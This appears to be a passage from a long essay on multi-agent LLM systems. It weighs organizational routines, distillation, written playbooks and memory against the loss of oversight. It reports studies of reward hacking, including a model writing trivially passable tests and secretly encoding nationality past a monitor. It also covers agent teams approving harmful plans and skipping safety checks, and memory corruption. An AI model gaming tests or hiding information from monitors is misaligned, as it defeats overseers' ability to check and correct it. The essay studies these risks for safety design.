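None of these experiments shows whether lateral messages help when two branches of a tree make incompatible assumptions. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) has part of the setup needed to test this. It compares the same agents under five arrangements, from no contact to full contact, including a tree with levels of eight, four, two and one agents from bottom to top. But all its agents answer the same question, so their subtasks can't conflict.

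A better test would use projects split into branches, with a conflict planted in half of them. One branch's documents might imply that the hospital repairs its own pumps, for example, while another's imply that the maker does. The other half of the projects would have no conflict, to show what messaging costs when there is nothing to discover. Every version would use the same model, the same division of work and the same total number of tokens, including those spent on messages:

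- A tree without lateral messages or shared files.
- The same tree, with calls able to message any other call that is still running.
- The same tree, with a shared board where calls post their assumptions and search for others.
- The tree without lateral messages, but with a list of assumptions in every answer and a separate call that compares the lists.

Some projects should also contain a false claim in one branch's documents, so that researchers can count how many other branches adopt it. If the plain tree found 40 percent of the conflicts and another version found 60 percent, about 100 projects with conflicts in each version would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

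If the versions with messages or a board caught more conflicts than the one that compares lists, direct contact would be giving the calls something their parents couldn't. If comparing lists worked just as well, the tree wouldn't need side channels, and inspectors wouldn't have to trace messages outside it. Lateral messages might also help with planted conflicts but lower scores on the other projects. Designers would then do better to open a channel only between branches whose work is likely to overlap, such as cost and risk.

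## Whether training can replace the routines in which organizations store know-how

When the hospital's buyer retires, her successor may never have heard of pump B, but he will still lend new devices to a ward for a week before ordering them, because the department always does. This is a routine, a repeated pattern of action that an organization continues even as its members change. Stateless calls carry no habits from one to the next, so a tree has to store its know-how elsewhere. Its developers can train it into the model or keep it in writing for later calls to read.

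### Memory in practice and truces between interests

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter likened an organization's routines to a person's skills. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, they argued that firms "remember by doing". A written procedure for the ward trial might leave out which ward to ask or how to get a frank opinion from its nurses. A department that runs several trials a year retains that knowledge through practice.

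Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce, in which people with different interests settle on a way of working and stop fighting over it. A rule that the hospital's engineer must approve every order above $50,000 may exist to catch technical mistakes, or it may have ended a quarrel about who controls the equipment budget. In the second case, it contains very little know-how. Calls that share an aim have no conflicting interests to reconcile, so they could do without the rule among themselves. But a model trained on the department's records would learn to seek the engineer's approval without learning why. Dropping the rule could also cause trouble, because the tree advises human staff, and an order that bypasses the engineer may restart their quarrel.

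Routines also leave some room for experiment. Fioretti and Neumann (2022), in *Hierarchy and diffusion of organizational forms*, discuss studies of routines that the same software recorded in a labor union, a statistical institute, a construction company and a meat packaging plant. They conclude that people explore a little while carrying out a routine, rather than only repeating its steps, though researchers have recorded few routines in such detail. This exploration can turn up a better method by accident, but that is less likely if every copy of a model looks up the same instruction and follows it exactly.

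### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aircraft took less labor to build as a factory's total output grew. If the first unit costs c, the nth costs about

cₙ = c × n⁻ᵇ,

where b measures how fast the factory learns. On an "80 percent curve", each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a unit by a fifth. That makes b about 0.32, and the hundredth unit costs about 23 percent of the first. The first hundred units together cost as much as 33 first units.

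Unless something is stored between stateless calls, each one costs as much as the first, so a hundred similar tasks cost 100 times as much as one. But a model that already has professional knowledge may cost much less at the start than a new employee. If each call costs less than a third of the employee's first attempt, the calls do the first hundred tasks more cheaply in total. The employee still does the hundredth task more cheaply unless a call costs less than 23 percent of her first attempt. Experience therefore matters most in long runs of similar work.

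Much of this learning seems to belong to the organization as a whole. Levitt and March (1988) report in *Organizational Learning* that in most studies total past output mattered more than the current scale of production, changes in technology or the experience of individual workers.

### How organizations learn the wrong lesson

Levitt and March also point out that routines make "the lessons, but not the history" of experience available to newcomers. The buyer's successor can run a ward trial without knowing which accident led to the first one. The lesson is easy to pass on this way, but he will have trouble telling when the reason for it has disappeared.

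An organization can also become so practiced at an inferior method that it never gives a better one a fair trial, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. For example, a method that costs $100 on its first use, and 20 percent less with each doubling of uses, costs $23 by its hundredth use. A new method that starts at $60 and improves at the same rate is 40 percent cheaper at the same level of experience, but its third use still costs $42, and it doesn't get below $23 until its 21st. A department that judges it after three attempts will go back to the old method. Developers can avoid this by testing both methods on many tasks with copies of the same model, if they can score the results reliably.

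Without reliable scores, organizations may learn lessons that have little to do with the results of their actions. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. If a firm succeeds whatever it does, it credits the routines it happened to adopt early. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* found signs of this in US bank mergers, where success is hard to measure. Acquisitions performed worse when managers thought their earlier ones had been more successful. The link was weaker for banks that had more varied experience and wrote down what they had learned. This is a correlation, so overconfidence may not be the whole explanation.

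A tree faces a similar danger if a supervisor can't tell good answers from bad ones and approves nearly all of them, because training will then reinforce whatever the calls did first. Pooling the experience of many copies may not help, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Levitt and March warn that organizations overestimate how much evidence they have when they combine experiences that aren't independent.

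### Forgetting and transfer

Routines can also fade. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied US shipyards in the Second World War and concluded that the yards very quickly lost what they had learned. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut quotes a summary by César Hidalgo that puts the loss at 15 to 25 percent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would have 3 to 14 percent of its knowledge left after a year.

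Better data greatly weakened this result. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used records in the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting and wrote that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's corrected figure as 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave about half to two thirds of the know-how after a year.

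The evidence from aircraft is stronger. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, had the labor hours for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed. Then the hours rose again, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain. Benkard let experience E shrink from month to month:

Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁,

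where q is the number of planes finished in a month and δ is the share of experience that survives to the next. The best fit was δ = 0.96, so 61 percent of the firm's experience survived a year. This one addition cut the model's squared error from 12.9 to 2.9, and neither a strike nor the scale of production explained the rise as well.

In this model, a factory that steadily builds q planes a month can never accumulate more than 25 months' worth of experience, since q/(1 − 0.96) = 25q. Lockheed's output varied between four and 42 planes a year, so its experience would level off at about eight planes at the slowest pace and about 88 at the fastest.

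Benkard's explanation is mainly about the workers. When Lockheed cut production, it laid people off and often couldn't rehire them later. Union rules let senior staff move into other jobs, so one vacancy could change who did as many as ten jobs. Executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set production back by disrupting workers' routines.

Experience also transferred poorly. Lockheed built a shorter version of the L-1011 in the same plants, but Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the production tasks overlapped. Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores for a year and a half. All were franchises of one corporation, but they had ten different owners. Costs fell as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge faded rapidly. It spread between stores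 with the same owner but not to those of other owners.

A trained model has neither problem in this form. Its weights don't degrade when nobody uses them, and every copy has what the model learned in training.

### Distillation round by round

Distillation puts a group's know-how into those weights by training each new model to give the previous group's answers directly. In the first demonstration, in 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran every part of the loop at once. While the model X learned from the group's latest answers, the second model, which stood in for the human expert, kept learning from new records how to split questions and combine answers. It had to keep learning because the subanswers it received changed as X improved.

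Besides the permutation puzzle, the tasks included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and working out a variable's value from a list of 64 definitions. Each task started at size 8 and grew whenever X matched 85 percent of its training answers. The method needed about twice as much computation per question as training on correct answers.

X was always somewhat less accurate than the group it imitated. Zhu, in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, described each round as two steps forward and one step back. If working as a group improves performance by a fraction a, and distillation then loses a fraction l, the next model is better only if

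(1 + a)(1 − l) > 1.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that ten agents who do 10 percent better than one would already provide a useful training signal. For performance to rise each round, distillation must then lose less than 9.1 percent of it. If distillation loses 5 percent, 20 rounds multiply performance by 2.4, and if it loses 10 percent, performance slowly falls.

The losses may also include things that no score measures. Zhu considered whether imitation would lose many small details, so that after 100 rounds the model's goals would no longer quite match its operators'. He replied that imitation serves mainly to get each new model started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from rewarding the model for actions its overseers approve of and having the stronger group audit it at random. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) pairs imitation with a similar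 safeguard, in which a person uses the model's help to check the model whenever it changes.

Researchers have since moved away from having a person show how to split questions. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on models that learn from rewards they give themselves, cites the 2018 work alongside LADDER, a method in which a model improves by turning hard problems into easier ones. The model writes the easier problems itself, so success with LADDER doesn't show whether a person's way of dividing a question, and the judgments behind it, would survive repeated training.

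### What the weights keep and what they lose

| | Routines | Distilled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of update | A new rule takes a day, a new habit months | Each change needs new examples, a training run and tests |
| Reach | Often one workplace or one owner | Every copy at once |
| Legibility | People can read the rules and watch the habits, but the reasons are often lost | Nobody can read the lesson directly, so supervisors have to test for it |
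| Rare cases | Unused routines fade, though people may remember a dramatic event | Training barely registers them unless developers add examples |
| Fit to one workplace | Close, because the routine grew there | Loose, unless developers train a separate model on local records |

Distillation is particularly weak on rare cases. If a dangerous mix-up of tubing occurs in one purchase in 10,000, a training set of 10,000 purchases has a 37 percent chance of not containing it at all. If it appears once, a model that gets only that case wrong is still right 99.99 percent of the time, so training does little to correct it. Levitt and March note that people, by contrast, overestimate the probability of striking events that have actually happened. A nurse who once saw such a mix-up will overestimate the chance of another, which makes her good at guarding against it. Developers can produce a similar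 effect by adding many versions of the case to the training set, but only if somebody has recorded it.

Training also reduces legibility in a way specific to trees. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition, and that the model may solve the task quite differently. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than dividing it. But it makes oversight harder, because although supervisors can read the tree's record of questions and answers, they can't assume that the distilled model reasons the same way. They could keep the records and have a full tree rework a sample of the model's answers, much as a firm audits some of its accounts.

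### Written playbooks

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used a third store, written notes that the model reads at the start of a task. They call the wider practice context engineering, which *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) defines as deciding what information reaches a model, in what form, and when. Many earlier methods improved the instructions for a single interaction, and *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) points out that knowledge therefore didn't accumulate.

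*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that builds a playbook that grows with use. One model fills three roles. As Generator, it attempts a task; as Reflector, it works out what helped or went wrong; and as Curator, it turns this into short notes. Each note has an identifier and counts of how often the Generator marked it as helpful or harmful. Ordinary code adds new notes to the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

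The table shows scores out of 100 for the model DeepSeek-V3.1. AppWorld tests agents that use everyday applications such as email. The other tests concern financial reports. Formula requires calculations, and FiNER requires choosing among 139 labels for each item.

| Test | No playbook | Playbook, correct answers available | Playbook, no correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, playbook written beforehand | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
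| Formula, playbook written beforehand | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| FiNER, playbook written beforehand | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER, playbook updated during the test | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |

On AppWorld the playbook worked almost as well without access to the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code ran. FiNER gives no such signal, and there the notes that ACE wrote during the test made the model do worse than it did with no notes. This is superstitious learning in a machine, and it is the more relevant result for oversight, where people often can't tell whether an answer was right. ACE tolerates some bad reflections, and in further tests it did worse than the plain model only when every update was deliberately harmful.

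A lesson that turns out to be wrong or private is easier to remove from a playbook than from weights. An expert can find the note and delete it, while removing one fact from trained weights is a research problem. Continual-learning research aims to update weights as new experience arrives, but Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the context generally takes fewer resources than changing the weights.

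### Notes that shrink, swell or go stale

A store of notes can lose its contents suddenly. Zhang and colleagues observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps the notes filled 18,282 tokens and the system scored 66.7. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens and the score fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 it scored without notes. A firm takes a similar risk when it replaces a thick manual with a one-page summary, though no employee forgets a whole job overnight. ACE avoids this by changing individual notes instead of rewriting them all.

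Long notes also cost money and take up context. Without caching, 2,500 leaves that each read a 20,000-token manual would process 50 million tokens for each question. Caching, in which the provider saves the processed form of a text that many calls share, makes this cheaper. In Zhang and colleagues' test with GPT-5.1, it cut the cost of input by 82.6 percent, which would bring the 50 million tokens down to the price of about nine million. But the manual would still take up 20,000 tokens of each call's context.

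Longer notes don't always help either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only brief instructions, such as a game with one fixed strategy, which may need a single rule. The context files that Gloaguen and colleagues gave coding agents raised costs without clearly improving their success rate. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore lets a system revise its method of writing notes as well as the notes themselves. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The system also reached a higher training score than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

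Skill files are another way to reduce how much an agent has to read. Each file explains one kind of job, and the agent sees only a short description until it decides to open the file. A library of 200 files of 3,000 tokens each would take 600,000 tokens to read in full, while 200 descriptions of 50 tokens each would take 10,000. The descriptions apply the pointer from Ought's designs to know-how, and they have the same limitation, because the agent has to recognize from the description that it needs the file.

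Notes also go out of date. "The maker of pump B takes four months to deliver spare parts" was true when the buyer learned it, but the maker may since have opened a local warehouse. A human department would probably hear about this from a supplier or a colleague. ACE's counters would reflect the change only if someone recorded that the note had misled a purchase. If the note keeps the hospital from buying pump B, it creates a competency trap, because nobody will find out that the note is wrong.

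Letting notes fade with age would be a crude remedy. If a note lost 4 percent of its weight each month, as Lockheed's experience did, it would keep only 23 percent after three years. The warning about the tubing would fade just as fast, although it would still be true. It would be better to give each note a date, a pointer to the evidence and a condition for rechecking it. Human routines usually lack this information, but a tree can record it in a few dozen tokens.

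### When to train a lesson in

Whether it is cheaper to train a rule into the model or keep it in notes depends largely on how often the rule is used. A 300-token rule that 2,500 leaves must read adds 750,000 tokens to every question. If training the rule into the model and testing it costs as much as processing three billion tokens, training becomes cheaper after 4,000 questions, or about 23,000 with the savings from caching. One hospital might not make that many equipment purchases in decades, but a company that serves thousands of hospitals could handle that many within months. General rules, such as reporting any danger regardless of the question, are therefore good candidates for training. Practices specific to one storeroom belong in notes, which the hospital can also correct without waiting for a new model.

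Neither store can replace routines that produce new information each time. The buyer learned something about pump B from the ward trial that wasn't in any document. A model distilled from past purchases would learn what such trials usually find and might recommend a pump without a trial. Its results would look good until a new device had a new fault. To keep the routine, developers would have to train the model to request the trial, and score it on both that request and its final choice.

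## What is given up when calls get memory, side channels and longer lives

A tree that kept notes, passed messages between branches and requested ward trials would look much more like the hospital's purchasing department than the bare tree did. But the designers kept calls short and isolated partly for safety, and each of these additions removes some of that protection.

### Why the calls were narrow

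Short tasks are easier to imitate because there are more examples of them, and developers can collect and check those examples much more easily. A ten-year career of about 20,000 working hours provides one example of how a person handles ten years of work, but 120,000 examples of how she handles ten minutes.

Isolated calls are also easier to follow. In a discussion of Ought's relay, a commenter said that an outsider can understand a bureaucracy by following the official flow of information if everyone in it only does their job. The commenter warned that training doesn't produce such members by default, because it may also reward telling the boss what he wants to hear.

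A call that only does the task in front of it has little room for aims of its own, but this depends on how developers train it as well as on how long it runs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through behavior its designers wouldn't want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action with the highest

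immediate reward + expected later rewards,

so it can learn to take a step now that makes a later score easier to get. MONA replaces this sum with

immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. In another experiment, a monitor checked the model's notes on loan applications for mentions of nationality, and ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality secretly. A supervisor who reads every message in a tree can therefore still miss what some of them convey.

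Rewarding every call for the tree's final answer can teach a model to write answers that manipulate later calls, even if each call is stateless and lasts only a minute. MONA removes that incentive, but it can't stop bad behavior that earns reward within a single step. It may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand.

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives another reason to keep questions small. He worries about "attacks", such as a clever argument that makes a normally cooperative person sabotage the group. Adding copies doesn't help, because the same argument would persuade all of them. He hopes to split every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He measures the complexity of a question Q as

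k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a person picking questions at random, in any of many sensible ways, would pick Q. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million such questions would contain no attack, which corresponds to a complexity of about 27 bits, but not that 10³⁰ would contain none, which is about 100 bits.

For a subquestion to be simpler than its parent, it must reveal little about the parent. If each question has 16 subquestions, someone who sees one should have at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent. This conflicts with the earlier remedy of including the parent's question with every subtask. Including it helps a call interpret its task, but also exposes the call to whatever the larger question contains. Christiano accepts that splitting questions this finely destroys some abilities. If no translator sees a whole French sentence, the translation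 gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and have to rely on a dictionary.

### Whether good members make a good tree

Yudkowsky objected that the good intentions of the members of a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" can't control a process that none of them understands. He added that letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether a given step served a good purpose.

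Christiano replied that misalignment, in which a system works against what its operators want, results from specific optimization pressures, which he hoped to keep out of the tree. He described two ways a group of cooperative members could still go wrong. Ideas may spread through the group because they are good at spreading, like Wentworth's gripping messages. Steps that are harmless individually may also add up to harmful optimization. For example, if one call works out what the user values and another works out how best to serve those values, the tree may pursue its own picture of the user's values instead of following the user's instructions. Christiano thought that common sense wouldn't prevent this, and that the people in the tree would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause trouble.

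Both men therefore reject the idea that good parts are enough, but they differ on whether designers can find and remove the harmful pressures. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* calls this an open question. It also concedes that after 100 layers of delegation, the lowest assistant would by default have a very distorted idea of what the operator cares about. To address this, Christiano would make each assistant extremely cautious, so that it checks with its overseer whenever it is unsure. On this view, a tree's safety depends partly on follow-up questions.

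### Teams that behave worse than their members

Shen and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether well-behaved models form well-behaved teams. They tried five models and three organizational structures on 12 tasks. Their Claude Opus 4.1 teams scored nearly three points lower on ethics than a single agent. Human raters judged 74 proposals on a scale from 0 to 1, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. In a further sample of 90 consulting teams with 3 to 16 members, structure made little difference.

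In one task, a bank wanted 25 percent more profit from lending. Its most profitable customers were often poor households that kept refinancing their loans. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans. Its answer scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team recommended targeting low-income zip codes, and scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value. Some of its members had raised ethical concerns, but the team only added a plan to document business reasons that the bank could show regulators.

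Shen and colleagues found narrow jobs and ignored objections in the transcripts, and they also found agents deferring to each other. In the news recommendation task, one agent approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. The transcripts don't show how much each of the three contributed. The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the consulting tasks and a hospital task but didn't shrink in the news task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

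In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by changing how the teams worked. In the hospital task, agents write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Since 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, the program must catch 27 of them to reach 95 percent, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore have to decide which goal to sacrifice.

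With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, a manager and eight coders caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for two weaker models. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's strength or its teams' results on another task.

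Team members tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they noticed that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it. The table compares each arrangement with the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of the improvement the researchers could explain by whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in points | Part explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
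|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with one coder as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a shared safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Combining the safety lead and the document also worked best in the news task, although Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent. The explanation was weaker in that task because testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were versions of Claude.

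These results support Yudkowsky's warning and count against the hope that identical copies with a common goal will look after the whole. They also give Christiano's side some encouragement, because the researchers found a specific cause and a remedy that mostly worked. The remedy resembles naming an accountable manager, a lesson that seemed not to transfer because a call has no career to protect. It works here because the lead's job covers the whole program and the lead may change any file.

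### Memory

Memory lets later calls use what earlier calls learned, but it makes mistakes harder to trace. In a bare tree, a supervisor only has to read what a call received to find out why it gave an answer. *MemTrace* (2026) points out that with long-term memory, the failure may have started in an earlier session, among a large amount of irrelevant history.

Even ordinary use can make a memory risky. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked office assistants the same questions using copies of their memory saved at different times. Larger memories led to more unsafe answers, even without an attacker. In one example, an assistant had processed emails granting one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It stored that range as the rule for European staff and then promised a third employee £20,000. The study's main measure counts only answers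 that memory made unsafe, not those it made safer, so it may overstate the net harm.

Irrelevant memories can also affect what agents do. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, 2026) stored preferences such as cost-consciousness, then gave agents tasks where these shouldn't matter. The preferences degraded the settings of 38 to 83 percent of actions, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this failure, so everyday rates are probably lower.

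Logs help only if somebody suspects a mistake. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory, and 97 percent of the resulting wrong answers cited the corrupted record, so they looked well supported. Once an answer was known to be wrong, the system traced the error to the right stage in 67 percent of cases and recovered the correct answer in 62 percent. A repair also has to correct everything the error has affected. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in conversations with two small models. Correcting the follow-up questions removed 27.5 percent of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2 percent, and correcting both removed 98.3 percent.

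A better design can recover some of the oversight without giving up the benefits of memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, warn that deleting a bad rule may not be enough, because an agent can derive it again from records of work that followed it. They compared several kinds of memory on three tests with three models. The average success rates were:

- 41 percent for a basic agent without memory of earlier tasks.
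- 49 percent with stored rules and summaries.
- 54 percent with raw records of earlier work.
- 60 percent with raw records from which the agent could derive temporary advice, discarded after each task.

Human routines tend to preserve a lesson without the history behind it. This design stores that history and works out the lesson from it again each time, which also gives supervisors the original evidence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer another safeguard, a monitor that checks what the agent has retrieved before it answers. The monitor caught 97 to 98 percent of the violations in their tests, though this figure doesn't count false alarms. Even an imperfect written memory is easier to inspect than the one in the hospital buyer's head, which no auditor can read.

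### Follow-up questions

Follow-up questions let a call clarify a badly posed subtask. They reduce oversight the least, because the messages still travel between a call and its parent. If each of 2,500 leaves exchanges 200 tokens with its parent, the record grows by 500,000 tokens, which another model can search.

The main risk is that a longer conversation gives a call more chances to persuade its parent of something false. If each message has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, ten messages have an 18 percent chance. Logging records the persuasion but doesn't prevent it. Limiting the number and length of questions would reduce the risk, and a fresh call that took no part in the conversation could review the parent's decision.

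### Lateral messages

Lateral messages could reveal conflicts between branches, although experiments have found little benefit so far. They also mean that the tree no longer shows every path information takes. A tree with 2,500 leaves, 50 parents and one top call has 2,550 links, but it would have over three million if every call could message every other.

A supervisor can log all these messages and still not know which ones influenced the answer. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how agents can reuse one false statement as a premise until the whole group accepts it. The log then contains many agreeing messages that look like independent support. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking where each claim came from and having agents check each other's claims. Source tracking would show that thirty agreeing calls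 had all relied on the same brochure.

Passing work between agents doesn't always multiply errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues had three agents revise an answer in turn. A score for made-up content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Review by other agents can therefore remove made-up content but also lose some true details.

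For most trees, a shared board that records the source of every claim is probably better than private messages. It helps branches find conflicts and gives supervisors one place to look.

### Longer-lived agents

An agent that stays for a whole project can keep an overview, which both Ought's relay players and the software teams lacked. But most of the original safety reasons for using bounded calls no longer apply. Developers have few examples of good month-long work to train the agent on, supervisors have to review a long history, and an early action can serve a plan whose results appear only weeks later.

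Adding a log to such an agent may not be enough. *Springdrift* (2026) argues that giving memory to an agent built for short sessions adds "recall without accountability", and proposes records that the agent can add to but not change. A supervisor could use these records to reconstruct past decisions, though not necessarily the reasons for them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that some model designs do part of their reasoning outside text, where a log can't capture it.

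Training the agent as MONA does would reduce its incentive to make hidden long-term plans, but would make it somewhat less capable. Designers could also limit the agent's powers. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead could edit everything, so its mistakes could spoil any of it. A lead able to stop a release but not rewrite the program would be less risky, but the researchers didn't test whether it would work as well.

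### Measuring the exchange rate

An experiment could measure how much ability each remedy adds and how much it weakens oversight. Researchers would give the same tasks and the same total number of tokens to a tree with no remedies and to versions with one remedy each, then test every version again with source tracking and review. They would count the tasks each version solved. They would also plant faults, including some that a model had tried to hide, and count how many the reviewers found in a fixed time.

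If f is the share of answers with a serious fault and d is the share of faults that reviewers catch, the share of answers with a fault that gets through is

f × (1 − d).

Suppose 10 percent of the bare tree's answers contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 80 percent of these, so 2 percent of answers have a fault that gets through. Memory might reduce faulty answers to 6 percent but make the faults harder to find, so that reviewers catch only 60 percent and 2.4 percent of answers have a fault that gets through. If memory also let the tree solve 12 more tasks in every 100, it would solve 30 more tasks for each extra missed fault. That might be acceptable for ordering pumps but not for setting drug doses. If source tracking raised the catch rate to 75 percent, only 1.5 percent of answers would have a fault that gets through, and the tree with memory would solve more tasks than the bare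 one with fewer missed faults. Planting about 150 faults in each version would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60 percent from one of 75 percent.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer a partial measure that takes less effort. A model grades whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. They say this should complement tests with models that try to evade monitoring, not replace them. A memory that is easy to oversee in its first week may not be after a year, so researchers should also save copies of it after 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks and repeat the measurements on each, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their fixed questions.
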